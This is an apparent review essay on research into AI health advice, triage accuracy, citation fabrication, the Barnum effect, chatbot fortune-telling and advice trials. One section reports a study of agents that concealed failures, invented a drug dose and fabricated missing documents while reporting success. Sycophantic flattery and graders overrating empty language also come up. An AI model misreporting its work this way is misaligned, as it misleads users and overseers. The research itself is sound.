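In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek). Two human experts rated the replies in each field, and the results appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Replies counted as problematic if they could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, without professional guidance. Of the 250 replies, 49.6% were problematic, with 30% rated somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

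A reply can be problematic without being false, for instance if it gives an unproven therapy the same weight as a proven one. The title of a news article about the audit, *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, therefore goes too far. The press release from the audit's publisher, BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, gives 58% as the share of Grok's replies that were highly problematic. That would be 29 of the 49 highly problematic replies in the whole audit, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the five chatbots did not differ significantly in quality. The news article instead gives 58% as the share of Grok's replies that were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI, which is more likely to be right.

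Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic replies. They typically called for a list, whereas closed questions often had one correct answer. People who ask a chatbot what to do about a symptom usually ask an open-ended question, so the worse result for those questions may be closer to their experience.

The chatbots refused to answer only twice, and both refusals came from Meta AI, one on anabolic steroids and one on alternative cancer treatments. The other replies were confident and carried few caveats, even on stem cells, one of the subjects where the chatbots did worst. A chatbot can refuse for reasons other than ignorance, so the number of refusals is only a rough measure of abstention, but it suggests that abstention was rare. All five chatbots wrote at a level suited to college students, which makes their replies harder for many readers to question.

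Tiller and colleagues chose fields prone to misinformation and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards it. BMJ Group acknowledges that this may have overstated the problem. Draelos and colleagues audited chatbots using questions in which patients seek advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that this audit found problematic replies in 21.6% of cases for Claude and 43.2% for Llama, and unsafe ones in 5% to 13%. An editorial, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), probably describes the same audit. One chatbot recommended that infants drink water, which is unsafe for them. Another, without considering the patient's history, suggested that heartburn was likely to be harmless, and the man with the pain under his ribs could easily receive a similar reply.

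Newer models have done better on some narrow subjects. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently rejected all eleven myths they were given. This is weak evidence against the *BMJ Open* result, because vaccines were already among the chatbots' best subjects there. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers eleven questions about a wrist injury. Its graders found inaccurate or misleading statements in four of the eleven replies from Copilot and four of the eleven from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but none in those from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. They judged none of the replies potentially harmful. Eleven questions are too few to give precise error rates, but the chatbots clearly differ too much for a single rate to describe them all.

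### Judging how urgent a case is

Physicians can decide in advance whether a patient should go to hospital now or wait a week, so answers to that question are easier to grade than general advice. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each case under 16 conditions, which gave 960 replies. Three physicians independently assigned the correct level of urgency: non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency.

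ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies too low. It rated 65% of the non-urgent cases too high and did well on the two levels in between, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians. Some summaries give error rates of 48% for emergencies and 35% for non-urgent cases, but those figures appear to be the shares that the system got right.

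The system recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. It did worse when the danger was still developing, as in diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) reports that in a case of early respiratory failure, the system described the danger correctly in its explanation but then gave the wrong advice. An attentive reader could have noticed the contradiction, but someone short of breath might have skipped to the recommendation.

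epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that when descriptions played down the symptoms, the odds of the advice shifting towards less urgent care were 11.7 times as high. It reports no significant effect of the patient's race or gender. ChatGPT's crisis messages for people with suicidal thoughts appeared inconsistently.

OpenAI objected that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT, KIOS reported in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. The objection has some force, because in a real conversation the chatbot could ask about a missing symptom and the patient could come back an hour later feeling worse. But chatbots may also perform worse in real use than in the test. The clinicians' cases presented the relevant facts in an orderly way, and patients may leave out the one that matters. In an Oxford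 trial, participants who consulted chatbots identified the condition only about a third of the time, although the models did far better when given the cases directly.

Two other studies found much better triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4.7% of all cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. Among the 50 high-risk cases, the figures were 8%, 16% and 22%. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy across six models. Half of its 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent every patient to hospital would have scored 50%. The models mostly erred in distinguishing patients who needed outpatient care from those who could stay at home.

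Given these results, it is wrong to claim that chatbots in general miss half of all emergencies. The results do not overturn the finding about ChatGPT Health, because neither study used the same cases and each covered only one branch of medicine. A set of cases with many textbook emergencies will produce a low error rate, and the 60 cases seem to have included many that were not textbook emergencies.

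### Whether the sources support the answer

A list of sources makes an answer look checkable, but no chatbot in the *BMJ Open* audit produced a fully accurate list, because the chatbots invented citations and made other errors. The median completeness score of the references was 40%, with the middle half of the scores between 20% and 67%.

Some newer models still invent sources. In the rosacea study, ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated between 18.2% and 50.0% of its references, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated between 10.0% and 58.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which leaves users with nothing to look up but does not send them searching for articles that do not exist.

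In other audits, the references were real. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* reports no fabricated links from four chatbots, though some links no longer worked. In *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, all of Gemini's references on cancer surgery were genuine, while ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok gave none. Results may differ partly because some chatbots search the web and others produce references from their training alone.

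A real source may not support the sentence that cites it. When Nelson Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines in 2023, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements, though today's systems may do better. The 51.5% figure comes from the literature review in *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which also cites a Pew Research Center study. In that study, people who saw a Google AI summary clicked on a source cited in it in only 1% of visits, so users are unlikely to discover a false citation.

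Huang and colleagues took 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google and compared the wording of the answers. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered from memory, 1.5% when it searched the web, and 1.0% in Google's AI summaries. Words of certainty also fell, from 1.0% to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in Google's summaries, according to the paper's table, although its abstract says that confident language stayed the same. Less hedging may be justified when a search has settled the question, but word counts cannot show whether it had.

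### Answers given when the information is missing

An auditor can test whether a model will abstain by removing information it needs. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to open files or search the web. They gave 200 tasks, each with something deliberately broken or missing, to agents built on 11 models. The table shows how often the agent's final report failed to disclose the problem.

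| What was wrong | Average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file did not contain the information | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file was unreadable, and the agent used a similar one without disclosing it | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the document | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| The document did not exist online | 60.7% | 0% |

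The tasks in which the file lacks the needed information come closest to unanswerable questions. Llama 3.1 405B gave an answer without pointing out the gap in 55% of these tasks, and Kimi K2 did so in 90%. In one task, an agent had to find a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto. It wrote in its working log that it had found none, but it chose a number anyway and gave a plausible explanation.

When the document did not exist, the agents wrote it themselves in 45% of tasks on average, saved it under the requested name and treated it as the download. GPT-5 often wrote such a file too, but it labelled the contents as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest.

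They call this behaviour deception, but their definition covers any final report that indicates more success than the record of the agent's actions does, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. The intention hardly matters to the user. Suppose the technician asks an agent to read her error log, the file fails to open, and the agent replies that the certificate has expired. Unlike "something is out of balance", this reply is specific and she can check it. But she will believe that it came from her log, and may give it far more weight than a guess deserves.

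GPT-5's result for the nonexistent document shows that agents can report such failures. Guo and colleagues think GPT-5 probably benefited from OpenAI's training against deception, though its results in the other tasks were close to the average. GPT-5 also judged all 11 models, including itself. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to models from 2026.

The wording of the task made a large difference. Many tasks required an answer in a set format, such as multiple choice, which leaves no obvious place for "I cannot tell". When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement, the share of undisclosed failures in one DeepSeek model fell from 87.5% to 47.5%. They also told the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual. Undisclosed problems fell from 77.5% to 30.0% of cases for GLM-4.5, but only from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2.

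## Why vague statements feel informative

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied why people find vague statements informative, mostly using personality tests and horoscopes. Their work points to three mechanisms. Readers fill in a vague statement with details from their own lives. They find it more credible because of who or what produced it. They also remember vague predictions that came true better than those that failed. These mechanisms usually operate together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

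### One personality sketch for 39 students

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, the psychologist Forer (1949) described a trick he played on his introductory class. The students had asked to take his personality test, a list of hobbies, reading matter, job duties and secret hopes. Thirty-nine of them filled it in, and a week later he gave each one a typed sketch with the student's name on it, but all the sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from an astrology book sold at newsstands. They included claims that the reader was outgoing at some times and reserved at others, and that she tended to be critical of herself.

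The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen gave it a 4, and nobody gave it less than 2. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, a review by Dickson and Kelly, gives a mean of 4.3. On average, the students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves. Forer then read the first statement aloud and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing. People tend to accept a general description as a precise description of themselves, which psychologists now call the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

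Most of the individual statements were probably true. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they were self-critical, as most people would. The students went wrong in what they concluded about the test. Suppose their answers were accurate and a genuine test would assign a statement only to people it fits. A fake test that tells everybody they are self-critical would be right for 38 of the 39 students, so a correct result multiplies the odds that the test is genuine by only 39/38, or about 1.03. Only 12 students agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, so a correct result on that statement would multiply the odds by 39/12, or 3.25.

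The students do not seem to have weighed the evidence in this way. Their ratings of the test were not significantly related to the number of statements they accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the test 4.

Forer had no comparison group, so we cannot tell from his demonstration whether a sketch based on real test results would have scored higher. The students also had reason to trust their instructor, so the ratings reflect his authority as well as what the students read into the sketch. The effect held up when Gonthier and Thomassin repeated the exercise with 2,269 French students, in results published in 2025. According to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, the average rating was 3.59 out of 5, and 77% of the students said, before they learned of the deception, that they would use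 the test professionally. The article also says 85% gave a rating of 4 or higher, which is hard to reconcile with that average.

A chatbot can also make this kind of statement about someone the user knows. If it tells the woman who quarrelled over her mother's house that her brother feels unheard but finds it hard to say so, she may be struck by how well it seems to understand him, even though the description would fit most brothers after a quarrel.

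### Sentences assembled at random

Forer's statements were meaningful, but in 2015 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested sentences that had no intended meaning. They used programs that pick impressive words at random and arrange them into grammatical sentences, and called the results pseudo-profound bullshit. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023), a later study that gave the same task to language models, includes this example: "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us."

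In the experiment that Herrera-Berg and colleagues copied, 198 people rated 30 such sentences on a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). They also rated ten mundane and ten motivational statements. The mundane statements scored lowest, the motivational ones highest, and the random sentences fell in between with an average of 2.56.

The rating scale does not really support Herrera-Berg and colleagues' conclusion that people saw through the nonsense. They treat any rating below 3 as a judgement that the sentence is not profound, but a 2 means "somewhat profound" and only a 1 denies all depth. An average of 2.56 therefore means that many people found some depth in the nonsense sentences.

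This is the clearest evidence that readers supply meaning themselves, because the sentences had no intended meaning and no famous name attached. Craig Dalton objected in 2016 that a random sentence can still give a reader a real insight. Pennycook and colleagues replied that the sentences remain bullshit because of how they were produced, whatever a reader makes of them. Both can be right, as with the woman and the poem about the old house.

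People differ in how easily such sentences impress them. Pennycook and colleagues found that people with higher verbal intelligence, and those more inclined to deliberate, were better at recognising the sentences as shallow. A later experiment with AI predictions suggests that these traits do not protect people from every kind of empty statement.

### Why obscurity can look like depth

In his 2010 essay *The Guru Effect*, Dan Sperber asks why readers admire obscure passages by respected thinkers when they would dismiss the same obscurity in a student's essay. He bases his answer on how people interpret one another.

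Listeners usually assume that what a speaker says is worth the effort of understanding. If they trust the speaker and cannot find the point, they keep looking, and the more effort they spend, the more they expect to gain. People can also accept a statement as true on someone's authority before they fully understand it, as children do with much of what they learn at school. Readers who trust a famous author may therefore blame themselves when they don't understand a passage, conclude that the thought is too deep for them, and credit the author for obscurity that should count as a fault.

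In a group, admiration for an author can grow far beyond what the writing deserves. Each admirer sees that others admire the author and takes this as further evidence of depth, although the others may have understood no more than he did. Those who have spent years on the texts also have a motive to defend them.

The argument depends heavily on the reader's prior trust, because without it most people would stop reading. It also does not imply that obscure writing is always empty. Some difficult passages are worth the effort, but a reader who has not understood a passage is badly placed to tell whether it is one of them.

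In a related 2008 study, Deena Weisberg and colleagues wrote explanations of psychological findings, some good and some circular, and added an irrelevant remark about the brain to half of them. They then asked 81 people without training, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts how satisfying the explanations were. The untrained readers and the students preferred the versions with neuroscience, especially when the explanation was bad, but the experts did not.

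This supports the view that signs of expertise make an explanation seem more credible. It is weaker evidence about vagueness, because the irrelevant remarks were specific and only the reasoning was empty. Technical words may impress readers more than technical pictures do. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that pictures of brains made articles more convincing, but when Robert Michael and colleagues repeated the test in 2013, in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, the pictures had little or no effect.

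Chatbots usually write plainly, so Sperber's argument only partly applies to them. But a technician who reads that her server has "a desynchronised state layer" may still assume that the phrase means something to people who know more than she does.

### Remembered hits and forgotten misses

Neither Forer's experiment nor the tests with random sentences and neuroscience measured whether people remember correct predictions better than wrong ones. Forer did test how well students remembered their own ratings, by asking 32 of them three weeks after the exercise. Eight remembered rating the sketch lower than they had, and none remembered rating it higher. He interpreted this as the students defending their self-esteem.

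Better evidence comes from a 1993 study by Scott Madey and Thomas Gilovich of how people remember events that bear on an expectation. When the expectation had no set date, people recalled more events that confirmed it than events that contradicted it. When it had a date, they recalled both about equally well. A date prompts people to notice when the expected event hasn't happened. Adding "by Friday" to "the pain will pass" may therefore make it easier to remember, as well as to prove, that the prediction failed.

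### Fictitious predictions from AI

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest AI equivalent of Forer's trick. The researchers had 238 people give the time and place of their birth, take a short personality test, and invest $10,000 of virtual money in a ten-round game. Each participant then received three predictions about their future investing, one supposedly based on astrology, one on personality psychology and one on an AI model. The researchers had written all the predictions in advance, with ChatGPT's help for the variations.

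The three predictions were nearly the same apart from their opening lines. The astrological one began with the Moon and Saturn, and the AI one with the "digital echo" of the participant's actions. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns in the long run, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would earn below-average returns.

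Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 on validity, reliability, usefulness and how personal it seemed. In the favourable group, the AI prediction scored 5.10 for validity (an estimate for a woman with a bachelor's degree, the statistical model's reference case). The astrological version scored 0.66 lower, and the personality psychology version scored about the same as the AI one. So the AI label seems to have made the prediction more credible than the astrology label did. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because participants had just played an investment game that an AI could plausibly have analysed, while an astrologer would have had only their birth details. Some preference for the AI was reasonable given what they had been told.

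Whether the prediction was flattering mattered more. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower for validity than favourable ones, whatever their supposed source. That puts the unfavourable AI prediction at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the fictitious predictions convincing, but this holds mainly for those who read favourable ones. In a thesis on the same 238 people, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) reports that favourable predictions also seemed more personal, reliable and useful. A sycophantic chatbot's flattery can therefore make its answers seem more accurate as well as more pleasant.

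People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a kind of superstition about AI. A simpler possible explanation is that the central sentences were nearly the same in all three versions, so anyone who recognised themselves in one would probably recognise themselves in the others. The link with paranormal beliefs supports the superstition interpretation better. Each extra point on a paranormal belief questionnaire, scored from 15 to 95, was associated with a rise of 0.02 in the AI prediction's validity rating, or about 1.6 points between the lowest and highest scores.

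More analytic thinkers were not more sceptical of the AI prediction. They rated it slightly more valid, though the difference was not significant. Familiarity with AI, astrology or personality psychology made no clear difference either. Deliberation may help readers notice when a random sentence is meaningless without helping them notice when a clear sentence has no basis.

### Fortune-telling with chatbots

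Many people in China knowingly ask chatbots for the kind of statement Forer copied from his astrology book. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23,340 comments from the social platform Xiaohongshu about fortune-telling with the chatbot DeepSeek, and on interviews with 26 users and six professional diviners. *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,842 posts and interviews with 22 users of various chatbots and fortune-telling apps.

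General readings based on birth dates and similar systems were the largest topic in the comments, followed by love and marriage (3,411 comments) and work, study and exams (3,195). Another 910 were about health, pregnancy or periods. Apart from the readings, these are mostly questions that people bring to any adviser when they are anxious and can do little about the outcome.

Users gave Ling and colleagues several reasons for asking a chatbot for a reading. Some do it for fun, and one said she usually consults the cards after she has made a decision. Others want comfort late at night, or help with small choices such as what to wear. The few who bring major decisions to a chatbot tend to treat the reading as one more point of view. Some are curious how it compares with a human fortune-teller. In the interviews by Li and colleagues, users also liked that the service is free and private, and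 that no question is too silly; one asked DeepSeek what kind of weapon she would be. Another, preparing for an entrance exam, did not believe the readings at all but felt less anxious after them.

People who ask for amusement or comfort need not be over-relying on the answers, but many users believe what they read. Of the comments, 42.8% expressed belief in the readings, 17.8% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. Li and colleagues warn that people who join such discussions are unusually open to divination, and that users are more likely to post about a striking success than a dull failure. The figures cover enthusiasts on one platform, not the Chinese public. A language model sorted the comments, and its agreement with human coders was moderate to substantial.

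One interviewee's boyfriend, who often drove abroad, kept asking DeepSeek to interpret tarot cards and tell him whether he had been caught breaking traffic rules. Sometimes it replied that the police might have seen him but were too lazy to write a ticket. That reply fits any day without a ticket, whether or not police were there. At other times it told him he would definitely get a ticket, which he could check. The couple thought it was almost always right, but the interviewee mentioned no written record, so wrong predictions they forgot could explain part of its apparent success.

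Other users caught errors. One complained on 8 April that the job offer promised by 7 April had not come. Many found that DeepSeek had miscalculated the chart that a traditional reading depends on. They usually blamed the model or the wording of the prompt, so wrong predictions did not weaken their faith in the method of divination.

Some users were less satisfied with the readings than the Barnum effect would suggest. Several told Ling and colleagues that the readings felt standardised, and one found them too "normal" because they always advised her to stay hopeful. Others missed the mystery of a human fortune-teller. A vague statement evidently loses some of its force when people see it too often or when it lacks the ritual that gives it authority. Online groups restore some of that force. When one member commented under a favourable horoscope that she would pass her exam, others replied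 that they would pass theirs too. This resembles the last step in Sperber's argument, in which people treat the fact that others believe something as evidence for it.

### Asking again until the answer suits

Unlike a human fortune-teller, who charges for each reading and may refuse to repeat one, a chatbot will answer the same question as often as the user likes, and its answers vary. A 52-year-old business manager told Ling and colleagues, "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it." Other users changed the question slightly each time, or repeated it until the answer felt right.

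This removes whatever information a reading might have held. Suppose half of all readings are favourable. Someone who is prepared to ask up to four times will get at least one favourable reading with a probability of

1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.94

whatever the future holds. The favourable reading reveals little except that the user kept asking. Some of the same users praised AI as more objective than a human diviner, who might tell clients what they want to hear. By asking again, they made the chatbot do the same.

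Users in the study by Li and colleagues also repeated questions, but often as a test. They entered the same birth details in two separate conversations and lost faith when the answers differed. Some compared DeepSeek with Gemini or ChatGPT and took agreement as a sign of accuracy. Contradictory answers show that at least one is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because models trained on similar texts can repeat the same traditional interpretation and vague answers easily agree.

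The same habits can affect ordinary advice. The woman might ask three times whether she should apologise, each time describing her brother a little less kindly, and stop when the chatbot answers in her favour. She would probably remember that answer as the chatbot's opinion.

### From belief to decisions

Forer, Pennycook, Weisberg, and Lee and colleagues all measured participants' ratings. Lee's participants had already finished the investment game when they read the predictions, and nobody in any of these experiments had to risk money, health or a friendship on what they had read. Lee's thesis proposes a further experiment to test whether AI predictions change people's behaviour enough to make the predictions come true.

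The interviews come closer to real decisions, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. One woman told Ling and colleagues that if a reading advises against small things, she hesitates over them for the rest of the day. Another user said he would not rely on AI for big decisions. Only six of the 22 interviewees used the tools weekly, so the study provides little evidence about long-term habits. In a simulated shop built by Liang and colleagues, empty rhetoric had no significant effect on the value of what buyers chose. That result may not apply beyond shopping, because a few long mystical conversations have reportedly ended in harm.

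People may well rate a statement as accurate and then ignore it. They may also act on a reading they claim not to believe, like someone who avoids the number 13 "just in case". Belief ratings cannot distinguish these people from those who believe a reading and follow it.

### When language models judge depth

Developers also use language models to grade the answers of other models, and a grader that mistakes empty language for insight could reward it on a large scale. Herrera-Berg and colleagues gave Pennycook's sentences to GPT-4 and five smaller models, with the same instructions the human raters had received. GPT-4 gave the random sentences an average of 3.70, compared with 2.56 from people. Instructions to reason step by step made no difference. With one or three rated examples in the prompt, GPT-4's ratings of the random sentences fell to about the human level.

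How much this matters depends on how the grades are used. GPT-4 rated all three types of statement higher than people did, by a similar amount, so it still put them in the same order. Overrating every answer equally does little harm when the grader is choosing the better of two, but it does more when an answer only has to reach a fixed mark, because an empty answer may then pass. Most of the smaller models overrated only the random sentences or overrated them the most, which can also change the order. In the scoring rule discussed earlier, such overrating would raise v, the credit for a vague reply.

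People and models both correctly rated mundane statements as the least profound. But the answer the technician needs, "the certificate has expired", is mundane. A grader asked to reward depth or insight may therefore mark down the most useful answer, even when it judges depth correctly.

Training on human ratings may contribute to the bias. Llama-2 with RLHF consistently gave higher ratings than Llama-2 without it. Herrera-Berg and colleagues call this only a hint, since it comes from one pair of models. One other model, Tk-Instruct, underrated even the motivational statements. All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to the graders that developers use in 2026. Developers can check by giving their grader the same 50 statements and comparing its ratings with the human ones.

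## Trials of medical and personal advice

In a trial, researchers give people a problem and an adviser, then record what they decide. Audits and belief ratings cannot measure those decisions. Trials of medical advice score each decision against one that doctors chose beforehand. Trials of personal advice record whether people followed the advice, how they felt weeks later, or whether they were still willing to apologise after a quarrel.

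### Ten medical cases and three chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to treat short written cases as their own. Three doctors wrote ten cases, with causes ranging from a common cold to gallstones and bleeding around the brain. The cases included irrelevant details, as a patient's own account would. The three doctors agreed on the best next step for each case from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each case.

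The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group consulted GPT-4o, another Llama 3, and a third Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants then chose a next step and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

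| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole case, named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right next step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right next step | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

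The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the next step. About 43% of those choices were right, compared with 20% for a random choice, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

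The press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots as less helpful than search engines. That description is fair for naming conditions but not for deciding what to do, which probably matters more to a patient. People in the control group could also rely on their own knowledge, so the trial did not compare chatbots with search engines alone.

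### Where the information was lost

Participants lost information at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full text, but in an average of about 69% of conversations with participants, probably because participants left out something the model needed. Fewer than 34.5% of participants then named a relevant condition in their answer, so the second loss (at least 34 percentage points) was larger than the first (about 26).

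Much of the second loss was under-reliance, in which the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition and the participant did not use it. But participants had good reason to be selective, because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. They did not have to give an answer before the conversation, so the trial cannot show how often good advice corrected a mistake or bad advice caused one.

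The researchers also read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would normally ask about other symptoms, since the patient may not know which ones matter. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what else the chatbot could suggest.

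The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, they started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In another, the chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room, which would be reasonable for a migraine.

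A few participants used the chatbot well. One apparently held back some information and later used it to test the conditions the chatbot had suggested, and others steered the conversation away from an error. But another participant justified a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The man with the pain under his ribs could go wrong at either point. He might not think to mention that the pain comes on after meals, which would suggest gallstones. Or he might mention it, get a list that includes both gallstones and a strained muscle, and decide he has a strained muscle.

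### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are out of date. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. In their data, a model's test scores were a poor guide to how well its users did. They gave the models 236 questions of the kind used in medical licensing exams, covering the same conditions as the cases. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got the matching case right.

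The models alone named conditions in nearly 95% of cases, so giving them more medical knowledge would hardly have helped participants with this task. It might have helped participants choose the next step, which the models alone got right only 56.3% of the time. Better questions and clearer answers from the models could have helped with both tasks, and newer models may well provide them. The objection is therefore strongest when it is about how the models converse with people.

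*SymptomAI* (2026) describes a much larger study of this point, which randomly assigned 13,917 people in the United States, through the Fitbit app, to one of five versions of a chatbot that assesses symptoms. The researchers expected that at least one version told to ask follow-up questions would include the right diagnosis in its top five more often than a version that let the user guide the conversation. This design addresses the first loss in the Oxford trial more than the second, because the planned comparison is of the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users took from it.

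*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates triage by a newer model, GPT-5.2, but much of the testing uses a simulated patient, also played by GPT-5.2. Bean and colleagues had earlier used GPT-4o to simulate patients, and these named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They also varied much less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or all ten chose a wrong one. GPT-5.2 may play a more realistic patient, but a good result with simulated patients is weak evidence that real patients would do well.

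### When there is no doctor to ask

Another objection is that a chatbot's advice should be compared with the care people would otherwise get, which for many would not come from a doctor. Someone who faces a long wait for an appointment, or cannot afford one, may have to choose between a chatbot and guesswork. Supporters therefore hope that medical chatbots will widen access to expertise and relieve overburdened health services.

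The Oxford trial partly answers this objection, because the control group had no doctor either. They chose the next step as well as the chatbot users did and were better at naming conditions. For people in their position, the chatbots of 2024 offered no measurable advantage. But the control group could use a free public website, written in their own language, that describes the health system they use. Where people have nothing comparable, searching might be less useful and a chatbot might help them more than a search would.

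Poor access to doctors also makes a chatbot's mistakes harder to catch. If a chatbot wrongly tells the man that he has strained a muscle, a doctor who examines him may find the gallstones, but without a doctor he has only the chatbot's reply to go by. Good advice also helps him more when he cannot see a doctor, so whether he gains overall depends on how often the advice is right and whether he can tell when it is wrong.

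### Whether readers notice inaccurate medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), later published in *NEJM AI*, tested how well people without medical training can judge medical answers. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, an online service where doctors answer patients' questions, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and based on their combined ratings, 56% counted as highly accurate and 44% as having low accuracy. In three experiments, the researchers then showed 300 people a selection of the doctors' answers and of the high- and low-accuracy AI answers.

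In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the accurate AI answers and 50% of the inaccurate ones, which is about the rate expected by chance. Their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they guessed right or wrong.

In the second experiment, participants rated the answers without knowing their source. They found the accurate AI answers more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and rated the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. They were also strongly inclined to follow the inaccurate answers, even when the advice could be harmful or send them for medical care they did not need. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when the researchers attributed them to a doctor.

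The doctors' answers were a weak standard of comparison. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors tend to contribute to such forums voluntarily and probably did not aim to write the best answer they could. One sample answer, on how to tape an athlete's fingers, is full of typing errors, and readers may have preferred the AI's tidier prose. An AI answer could also be labelled "low accuracy" if three physicians rated its accuracy "Maybe" and the fourth rated it "Yes", so some of these answers may have been merely incomplete. The study still suggests that readers can find a doubtful answer as convincing as a doctor's, but it recorded only what they said they would do.

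Vagueness can hide a poor answer. In one case, a patient asked whether surgery to reduce the size of the lungs would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and said the usual treatment is to drain the air with a tube. The AI replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The patient would not learn from the AI's reply that the surgery is the wrong treatment, even though the reply may sound more careful than the doctor's plain "no".

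### Following personal advice after a single conversation

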